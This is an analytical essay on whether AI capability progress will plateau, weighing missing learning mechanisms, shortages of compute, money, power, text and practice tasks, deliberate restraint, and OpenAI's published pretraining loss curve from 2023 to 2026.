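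Poor generalisation would show up as a stall on new tasks that have few examples and that no developer has trained for. Models would improve in each field as developers collected data for it, and they would score well below their usual level on unfamiliar kinds of test.

### World models

Like Silver and Sutton, Yann LeCun wants agents to plan with a world model, and he thinks language models lack a good one. Before he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, he said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. His new company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative.

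LeCun objects partly to what today's models predict. A generative model has to predict the raw data, whether words or pixels. In a video of a glass sliding off a table, most of the pixels depend on reflections and other details that no one could forecast and don't matter. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses the scene into an abstract description and predicts only how that description will change. It can represent the fall and ignore the reflections. A larger generative model would also get better at predicting the details, but on this view much of its extra capacity would be wasted.

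LeCun also thinks that watching is not enough. A recording shows what happened after the action someone took, but not what would have happened after a different one. He therefore pairs the system that observes with one that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. Supporters hope this approach will extend beyond physical tasks. An agent with a good model of cause and effect could break a goal like "launch in a new market" into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. According to Transformer, agents can so far rehearse actions in this way only for fairly short and specific tasks.

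Results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 count against the broad version of this argument. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the state and plan its moves. Language models can therefore predict the effects of actions in new environments of this kind. A kitchen is much harder to describe with logical rules than a turn-based game, so LeCun could still be right about the physical world. Even there, an abstract predictor may not be necessary. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build very large generative models that simulate the world, which is the approach LeCun rejects.

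LeCun's own recent work suggests that world models alone would not be enough either. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU Center for Data Science, November 2026) describes a project by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues. A robot can practise for millions of steps and still meet an object that weighs less than expected, so they built a world model that responds to such mismatches while it is planning. A world model that stops learning therefore has the same weakness that Tworek sees in language models.

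If LeCun is right about what is missing, progress would stall in physical work with unfamiliar objects and places, and in long plans whose effects nobody has described in text. Programming and mathematics would be largely unaffected.

### Explicit symbols and rules

A rule with variables applies to any values those variables take. Anyone who knows the procedure for long multiplication can use it on numbers of any length. A neural network that has learned multiplication from examples may have learned something that works only for numbers like those in the examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules of this kind. Bakshi cites Marcus and Ernest Davis's 2019 argument that statistical pattern recognition is too weak to generalise robustly to new combinations of familiar parts.

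On this view, more examples widen the range where the network's approximation of a rule holds, but they never turn the approximation into the rule itself. The Decoder describes a result from Apple researchers that fits this view, a "reasoning collapse" in which reasoning models failed on problems outside the patterns they had learned.

However, models no longer have to hold every rule in their weights. They can write and run a program that multiplies exactly, and they can write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. That requires very reliable use of symbols.

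Both sides can cite this result as support. Marcus could say that the model needed the proof checker, which is a symbolic system. His opponents could say that the model learned to use symbols through ordinary training, without anyone building them into its architecture. If the question is whether scale and experience are enough, his opponents have the stronger argument, because tools like Lean and programming languages already exist and any model can learn to use them.

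Marcus has not changed his position. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, from March 2026, he cited a bet by OpenAI's chief executive that there was a new architecture still to be found, one that would improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build general intelligence. But a researcher can expect a better architecture and still think the present one would reach general intelligence more slowly. Executives' remarks are poor evidence in any case. By September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was suggesting that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first general intelligence, Live Science reports. Whether Marcus is right that scaling "hasn't" led to general intelligence depends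 on the definition, but his description of the case for scaling as steadily crumbling did not hold up through the year.

If he is right about networks themselves, models should keep making errors on long, exact procedures whenever they work without code or a proof checker. When they have those tools, he would need to find a plateau on other tasks, most likely ones that require strict consistency but that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

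### Making and criticising explanations

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that progress towards general intelligence is limited by theory and that more data or scale won't help. Thomas follows the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch in holding that knowledge grows when people guess at an explanation and then try to refute it. A good explanation accounts for what we see by mechanisms we don't see, and is hard to change in any part without spoiling the whole. Thomas defines intelligence as efficiency in creating such explanations. By this definition, a model can be highly competent because it has absorbed other people's explanations, yet have little intelligence.

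Part of the argument rests on the known result that no amount of passive data can determine the effect of an intervention unless the learner also makes some assumption about causes. Suppose a weather record contains many falling barometers followed by storms. The record alone can't settle whether the barometer causes the storms or low air pressure causes both, because both hypotheses can fit it perfectly. Yet they disagree about what happens if someone pushes the needle down by hand. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(storm | needle low) can be the same under both hypotheses while P(storm | do(needle low)) differs, where "do" means that someone sets the needle instead of just reading it.

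Thomas adds that a model can't invent the assumption it needs. Its architecture, token vocabulary and context length fix the set of functions it can represent, which Thomas calls its hypothesis space. Training picks out a function from this space but never enlarges it. A pocket calculator similarly contains real knowledge of arithmetic but can't arrive at a new kind of mathematics. The model therefore can't correct some errors, because it can't express the ideas needed to correct them.

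The result about causes is sound, but it applies to learners that only watch. An agent that learns from experience can run experiments, and text also contains reports of experiments by other people. So this part of the argument counts against pretraining on passive data, but only weakly against the full sufficiency thesis.

A fixed hypothesis space does not by itself rule out new theories, because the space includes every text the model could write, and a new theory can be one of those texts. In the same way, a word processor with fixed code can hold a theory that nobody has thought of yet. The hard part is finding the theory and recognising that it is good, and more computation or experience might help with both. Thomas also accepts that adding external memory changes the space, and today's agents have external memory.

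Thomas argues that when models appear to make discoveries, the intelligence comes from the human user, who chooses the questions, spots the mistakes, brings in outside facts and keeps the conversations that went well. This could be true of the Riemann proof, given Alpöge's part in it, but not of the games in ARC-AGI-3, where no human guides the model while it guesses the rules and tests its guesses. Those games, however, are set in small artificial worlds that somebody designed to be solvable.

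Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and visiting researcher at Anthropic, reports a gap like the one Thomas describes. He built BootLoops, a toolkit that uses Claude to look for unsolved problems with similar mathematics in different fields. It helped researchers produce 36 preprints in three months. In one project it solved 30 integrals from particle physics, 15 of them for the first time. Yet Schwartz says the model can identify what it is able to calculate but not always which questions matter to a field (UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*). If Thomas is right, AI should keep getting better at answering questions that people have already made precise, but its progress should stall on finding the questions or concepts a field lacks. ARC Prize plans to test something close to this in early 2027 with ARC-AGI-4, which targets what it calls the "invention gap".

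### The signatures compared

| Candidate and advocate | Mechanism in question | Where progress should stall | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning (Tworek) | Updating the weights during use without losing old skills | Jobs in which know-how builds up for months and resists notes | Mostly absent; stored notes and context do part of the work |
| Generalisation (Sutskever, Chollet) | Drawing a broad principle from a few cases | New tasks with few examples and no targeted training | Present; efficient in puzzles and uneven elsewhere |
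| World models (LeCun) | Predicting the effects of actions in an abstract form | Physical work in unfamiliar settings; long plans that no text describes | Present in turn-based games; short-range in robots |
| Symbols and rules (Marcus) | Rules that hold for any value of a variable | Long, exact procedures without code or a proof checker | Present through tools; disputed within the network |
| Explanations (Thomas) | Guessing at new mechanisms and criticising the guesses | Research in which nobody has posed the right question | Present in small artificial worlds; disputed in science |

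Only continual learning is still clearly missing from the models in use, though people disagree about how much of it notes can replace. The other mechanisms exist in some form, so the debate is now about how broadly they work and how many resources they require.

Bakshi thinks it is a mistake to look for one ingredient. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that progress on one can't substitute for progress on another. If so, supplying a missing ingredient would end one stall, but another would follow. Bakshi keeps a constraint only if any general intelligence would have to meet it. But humans are the only known example of general intelligence, as he acknowledges, so it is hard to tell which human traits pass that test. In 2020, for example, many people would have said that a machine needed a body to understand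 ordinary language.

### Can inefficiency alone cause a plateau?

If most of these mechanisms are present but inefficient, whether progress can still level off depends on the kind of inefficiency.

Suppose an AI system needs k times as much experience as a person to reach any given level of skill, and its experience grows by a factor of g each year. It then trails a learner with human efficiency and the same supply of experience by log k / log g years. If k is 130,000, the ratio for driving, the delay is a little over seven years when experience grows fivefold each year and 17 years when it doubles. The system keeps improving in both cases, because a constant k, however large, delays progress without causing a plateau.

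Progress can plateau even if no mechanism is missing, because each additional piece of experience may teach the system less than it would teach a person. Suppose the error on a task shrinks as 1/D^b, where D is the amount of experience and b is 0.01. A fivefold increase in experience then removes only 1.6% of the error, and ten years of fivefold increases every year remove about 15%. Progress that slow is a plateau, and an outside observer would find it almost impossible to tell from one caused by a missing mechanism.

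Inefficient learning can also cause a plateau when the supply of relevant experience can't grow. Tworek points out that a company's founder may wait five to ten years to learn whether an early decision was good. If surgeons worldwide perform a rare operation 200 times a year, a system that needs 20,000 cases will take a century to learn it from experience. Compute and investment could keep multiplying while the system's skill at this operation barely improved.

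Many ordinary jobs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each project has its own client, code and unwritten rules, and might involve only 500 decisions. A system that needs 5,000 decisions to learn how a project works won't learn it before the project ends. Data from earlier projects help only as far as those projects resemble the new one. Continual learning would therefore achieve little in such work unless the system also learned from fewer examples.

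Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) relays social-media reports that Core Automation is working on methods that might need as little as a hundredth of the data. In the driving example, with fivefold annual growth, that gain would shorten the delay by less than three years. In the 500-decision project, it would cut the requirement from 5,000 decisions to 50, so the system could master the job with most of the project left.

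## The case that the inputs will run short first

On this third view, the learning method is good enough to reach general intelligence, but progress levels off because compute, money, electricity, human text or useful practice tasks stop growing fast enough.

If every input stopped growing at once, the stall would not count as a plateau. A shortage of one input while the others keep growing is harder to interpret. Suppose companies had used up all the good text but kept buying chips. Someone who tracked only chips would see rising investment and flat capability, and might conclude that the method had failed.

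*From AGI to ASI* argues that perhaps the central question is whether scaling can continue for long enough. If AI reached human level, companies with enough chips could run millions or billions of copies, each much faster than a person. It is hard to deny that together these copies would amount to a superintelligence, even if none was cleverer than a human. But it is unclear whether chips, energy and money can keep growing through many more orders of magnitude.

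But this argument assumes that human-level AI already exists, so it doesn't show that scaling can produce it. The same paper reports fairly broad agreement that today's methods won't reach that level without additions such as continual learning. The argument therefore supports the third position mainly for progress beyond human ability.

### Compute

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

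The scaling law provides a rough estimate of how much such a slowdown would reduce yearly progress. If the exponent is 0.05 and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by g^(−0.05) each year. With sixfold growth, that factor is 0.914, so the reducible loss falls by 8.6% a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Basis for the figure | Yearly cut in reducible loss | Years to halve reducible loss |
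|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | Chip sales in 2023 | 8.6% | 8 |
| 2.5-fold | Chip sales since 2024 | 4.5% | 15 |
| 1.5-fold | Better chips, flat spending | 2.0% | 34 |

The method is equally good in all three rows, but progress in the last row is slow enough that many people would call it a plateau.

Chip sales only illustrate the growth of training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was roughly quadrupling each year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

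If the two companies started with 20% and kept up that pace, they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute within five years. After that, their compute couldn't grow much faster than everyone else's. They also divide their chips among training, research and serving customers, so training could slow down even while their total grew, or speed up if they served fewer customers.

Construction schedules could also limit scaling. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects the trend to resume, according to a newsletter in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Unless companies spread their training over several sites, the largest runs could stop growing for much of 2027 because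 the next buildings aren't finished.

### Money and electricity

Once the leading companies can't take a larger share of existing chips, they will need the whole industry to build faster. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would then have to more than double annually, even with chips improving. Three doublings from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

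Spending is still rising fast. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their guidance for the full year is $720–740 billion.

However, the spending has outgrown the cash that pays for it. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, and it did. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the five spent $556.9 billion from January to September and generated $542.9 billion. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) notes that this was the first such shortfall in a data series that starts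 in 2011. If both of Epoch AI's growth rates held, the gap would be about $370 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. The companies would have to cover it from savings, loans or new shares.

Some of these companies can borrow easily. Investors placed orders for about $115 billion of a $25 billion Microsoft bond issue, Globes reports, while the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's credit to negative. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's shares fell in October after earnings that at first looked strong, and that investors seem to be growing wary of data-centre spending in general.

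Much depends on how quickly AI earns money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and growth like that would justify a lot of borrowing. Analysts nonetheless expect spending to level off. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays roughly flat until 2030, a path close to the last row of the table. But recent estimates have been too low. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies' planned spending in 2026 rose from about $640 billion to at least $720 billion between January and October.

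Even flat spending would not stop progress immediately. Companies would keep adding better chips to their existing stock, and researchers could go on training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029 if growth in compute slows.

A shortage of electricity could slow the build-out even if funding continues. The world's data centres have about 120 gigawatts of capacity, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects another 120 by 2030, three quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If both then tripled their capacity every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, they would need about 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, more than the 90 gigawatts the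 IEA expects the whole industry to add for AI by 2030.

Power lines are the slowest part to build. A large data centre or a renewable power plant can take one to five years, but new transmission can take three to five times longer. Some companies generate electricity on site instead, though turbines are scarce too. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids can now support, and the IEA says not all of it will be built. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects shortages of memory, power equipment and advanced chip packaging to persist for years. More efficient chips partly offset the limits on power. When OpenAI tripled its power capacity, for example, it got about four times the compute.

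### Human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely cited estimate of the supply of text. It puts the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and projects that language models will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *From AGI to ASI* still relies on that work in predicting that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

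*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Most draw on Common Crawl, a web archive that probably holds more than 100 trillion tokens, including duplicates and junk.

How soon the text runs out depends on how fast compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the most from a training budget when they increase model size and data in roughly equal proportion, so the data they need grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 20-trillion-token training set has to grow about 2.2-fold a year, and it reaches 300 trillion tokens in a little over three years. If a chip shortage slowed compute growth to 2.5-fold a year, reaching 300 trillion would take about six years.

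Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fade quickly. Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for repetition in their count of 300 trillion tokens, so four passes don't raise it to 1,200 trillion.

Using the same text better might help more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train a model when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. Making the model larger and repeating the data eventually led to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training text and predicts new text worse. They countered this with a penalty on large weights about 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models independently and combined their predictions. With these changes, they matched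 their baseline using 5.17 times less data.

If that gain held for the largest models, it would postpone the text shortage by about two years at fivefold growth in compute. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that the advantage persists with more data, but this is a long extrapolation, because the experiment used 200 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of a 20-trillion-token training set.

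### Tasks to practise on

RL needs gradable tasks of the right difficulty. A model learns almost nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because no attempt earns a reward to reinforce, or if they all succeed, because there are no failures to compare them with. For example, if a model solves a problem 99% of the time and tries it ten times, there is about a 90% chance that every attempt succeeds. As the model improves, a given set of tasks therefore eventually stops being useful for training.

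Inputs may already be running short. Will DePue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that RL let developers use math and coding problems from the internet as a new source of data, but that they are quickly running out of hard ones. He gives no count, and the supply of tasks is harder to measure than the supply of text. The supply of tasks can also grow faster, since people can write new problems and coding agents can build new simulations. *From AGI to ASI* argues that wherever a good simulator exists, more compute straightforwardly yields more experience.

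Inputs are more likely to run short where there is no good simulator and outcomes take years, as with a founder's early decisions. Grading is another limit, because a model's work becomes harder for people to judge as the model becomes more capable.

### What can make up for a shortage

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* puts this gain at about threefold a year, mostly from many small improvements. Each year, a dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the three rates shows "effective compute" growing about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten.

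If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, the yearly cut in reducible loss would fall from about 11% to 7%, so progress would slow markedly but not stop. This estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so testing them takes many chips, and a shortage could slow the search for algorithms that need less compute.

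Synthetic data could relieve the shortage of text. *RePro* (2025), for example, rewrites web pages that developers would otherwise discard. But generated text can be less varied than human writing and less faithful to the world, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can get worse. A more promising approach resembles AlphaZero's training. The system spends extra compute searching for a better answer than its first one, then trains on the result, so the next search starts from a stronger model. This uses compute to produce training data, but only if the system has a way to check which answers are better, so it works best in fields such as mathematics and programming.

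AI can also do some of the research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, and Anthropic has measured a speedup in its own work. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Adding AI researchers should help most with problems they can solve by thinking or with small experiments. They can't get a power line built sooner, and they still have to wait for large training runs to finish. Research may also get harder as people use up the easy ideas. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether such limits would halt progress for years or only slow it.

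### Deliberate restraint

Companies and governments could also choose to limit AI development. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed such limits. A two-month delay is too short to produce a visible plateau. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 30% in that time, enough to cut the reducible loss by 1.3%.

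Longer restraint would need wider agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws requiring independent audits of companies' risk assessments, testing of models, and employee-level access for outside evaluators. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Audits and testing could delay a model without limiting how capable it could be. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, though Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know when that was the case.

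*From AGI to ASI* suggests that a serious accident, military misuse or a public backlash could lead to a stricter slowdown, but that competition between companies and countries might override it. Local opposition to data centres could have a similar effect, even if no one intends to limit AI's abilities.

Outsiders could easily mistake deliberate limits on training for a failure of the method. If a law capped the size of training runs, companies could still buy more chips to serve more customers, so chip sales and revenue would climb while the best models stayed the same. Conversely, a company whose latest run had disappointed would have a motive to describe the delay as caution. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into training and whether anyone had tried a larger run. If nobody had, the plateau would not be evidence of what the method could do.

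## Did pretraining stall between 2023 and 2025?

AI companies spent more every year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but for more than two years no larger model improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many observers concluded that pretraining had stalled. They couldn't check, because the companies kept their models' pretraining losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have finished pretraining but had no RL or other further training. The loss had barely fallen for most of that period, but it dropped steeply in 2026.

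### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

During 2024 the leading companies released strong small and mid-sized models but did not release their largest ones. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, notes that Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then quietly removed the date from its website. Google hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced a year earlier. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations, and a report in The Information that OpenAI's Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, improved on it far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

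In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at the research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed talk of an end to scaling as "fear, uncertainty and doubt". They said Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as expected for its size, and that Anthropic was using it in-house to generate training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI replied that both stories could be true. It argued that a company with a much better model would have sold it, since OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription and some customers would clearly pay for such a model. This is a good argument that the large models weren't much better than earlier ones. It doesn't show that they fell short of the scaling law's predictions, because the law predicts only modest gains from modest increases in compute.

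The same month, Ilya Sutskever said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". A year earlier he had called the data situation "still quite good". He was worried about the supply of text, so his remark supports the view that pretraining is running short of inputs more than the view that the method is failing.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. One set of notes, *GPT 4.5*, called it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". But outside estimates put its training compute at only about ten times GPT-4's, while a full step in OpenAI's numbering had usually meant about a hundredfold increase. Under the scaling law, a tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss only about half as much as a hundredfold one, so a smaller improvement was to be expected. GPT-4.5 also looked worse next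 to reasoning models, which had been trained with a kind of RL that it lacked.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* called the model "a significant leap in intelligence". Many users found it a modest improvement, and some took that as further proof that scaling had stalled. But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

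### The loss record

OpenAI tested 13 models on company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the code as a fixed snapshot kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. (These percentages are geometric means, because loss is an average of logarithms.) Almost three years after GPT-4, the base model of GPT-5.2 was hardly any better. The clear exception was GPT-4.5, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

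The steep fall began with GPT-5.3. Losses dropped below 0.8 and then to about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The second line covers less than a year of releases, though, so it is a weak basis for predicting 2027.

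Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record to confirm his 2025 view that pretraining was still improving but had become boring. He is right about the curve as a whole, but in the data through December 2025, GPT-4.5 is almost the only support for his view.

Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. This matters because a loss that stays flat for three years is evidence against the scaling law if pretraining compute grew a hundredfold in that time, but is what the law predicts if the compute for each model hardly grew.

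### How much did pretraining compute grow?

Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But OpenAI prioritized post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning (RL), because an extra dollar improved models more there.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the choice as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and running models for customers. Companies couldn't afford to scale up all three. They also didn't have enough chips in one place to do a much larger training run efficiently.

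The cost of serving customers affects the loss in another way. A company can spend a given training budget on a large model trained on a moderate amount of text, or on a smaller one trained on far more. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but past a certain point its loss is higher than the larger model's would be. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that leading companies train on up to 100 times as much data as would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. So a company can increase its training compute and get a model that is cheaper to run instead of a much lower loss.

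OpenAI's engineers blamed data for at least part of the difficulty. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* (April 2025) summarises a talk in which the GPT-4.5 team said that compute no longer limited their best models, because good data had not kept up. They estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do, and expected to close some of the gap by "stacking data efficiency wins 10% here 20% there". Such gains compound, so ten improvements of 15% each make a fourfold improvement.

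The data explanation and the compute explanation can both be right if they apply to different models. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI had the compute for a larger run but found good data scarce. With GPT-5, it put its compute elsewhere. Whether or not this is right, GPT-4.5 is the most informative point on the scaling curve before 2026, because it was the only time in those years that OpenAI greatly enlarged a pretraining run and released the result. Critics took the model as proof that pretraining had stalled, but it is better evidence against a stall because its loss fell.

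OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It attributes a smaller part to AI's help with the research, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. LessWrong user gw gives a similar but more detailed account in *gw's Shortform* (2026), saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for further, larger runs.

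gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to know it is true. It fits the dates well. But "failed to scale up" could mean that OpenAI had trouble getting thousands of chips to work together, that it ran short of data, or that larger models disappointed and never came out. Only the last would suggest a limit to the method itself, and a temporary one at that.

### Can the curve be trusted?

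OpenAI's sample of code is small, so some of the pattern may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the large fall. If the sample had only 100,000 tokens, and the difference in loss between two models had a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.003. The real error would be several times larger because neighbouring tokens are related, but still well below the 0.15 fall in loss between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. A more serious problem is that a small sample from one company may not represent code in general, let alone other text.

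OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. The new tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024, has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If it split the sample into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its models may have improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the curve suggests. The switch can't explain the fall in 2026, because it came two years earlier.

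The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that the curve's shape may come from using code as test data. Companies now train their models with more emphasis on code, so newer models may predict code better without having improved as much at anything else. OpenAI likewise says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Ord's objection mainly casts doubt on the steep fall. A growing share of code in the training data should have lowered the loss before 2026 as well, which makes the flat stretch harder to attribute to the choice of test data.

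In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on web text, code and a mixture of other data. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the losses for differences in tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, and his conclusions about capability hardly changed depending on which one he used.

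This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it. Models from many companies can show a strong correlation between code and other text even if one company changed its data mix in early 2026. OpenAI could test the objection directly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

### The unknown floor

Even a perfectly measured curve would be hard to interpret when it flattens, because nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, of OpenAI's code. A flat curve could mean that the model is near the floor and has learned nearly everything the sample can test, or that it is far above the floor and has stopped learning things it could still learn.

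In 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that GPT-4's loss of 0.91 was near the floor. Later models' losses rule that out, since the floor must lie below the lowest loss any model has reached, but the floor could still be anywhere in a wide range. OpenAI next expects new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the table uses 0.70 as the next step.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at GPT-4's 0.91 | Share of it removed by 0.76 | Share of the remainder removed by 0.70 |
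|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 37% | 23% |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 58% | 55% |

If the floor is 0.30, the 2026 record is good early progress, and much more improvement is possible. If it is 0.65, more than half of the possible improvement on this measure has already happened, and a flattening in the next few years would not be surprising even if the models kept improving. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same kind of data, plot loss against compute and estimate where the curve levels off. That estimate is unreliable when the largest model is still far from the floor.

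OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. This is plausible because a difficult ability may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token program depends on whether a difficult algorithm is correct. A model that can't tell gives the right token a probability of 50%, and one that understands the algorithm gives it 99%. This improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00007, which is too little to see on a chart. But the argument also makes OpenAI's claim hard to refute, because a defender of pretraining can interpret almost any flat curve as approaching a floor. Checking the claim requires separate tests of ability.

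### Does a lower loss bring more ability?

Reasoning models have shown that ability can rise without any fall in loss. Loss can also fall while ability stays flat. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, compared models of different sizes from two open families, OPT and Pythia. The OPT models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, a 240-fold increase, and the Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion. Each model answered 250 questions from MMLU's mathematics section, 250 multi-digit arithmetic problems, and 250 questions about whether two sentences meant the same thing.

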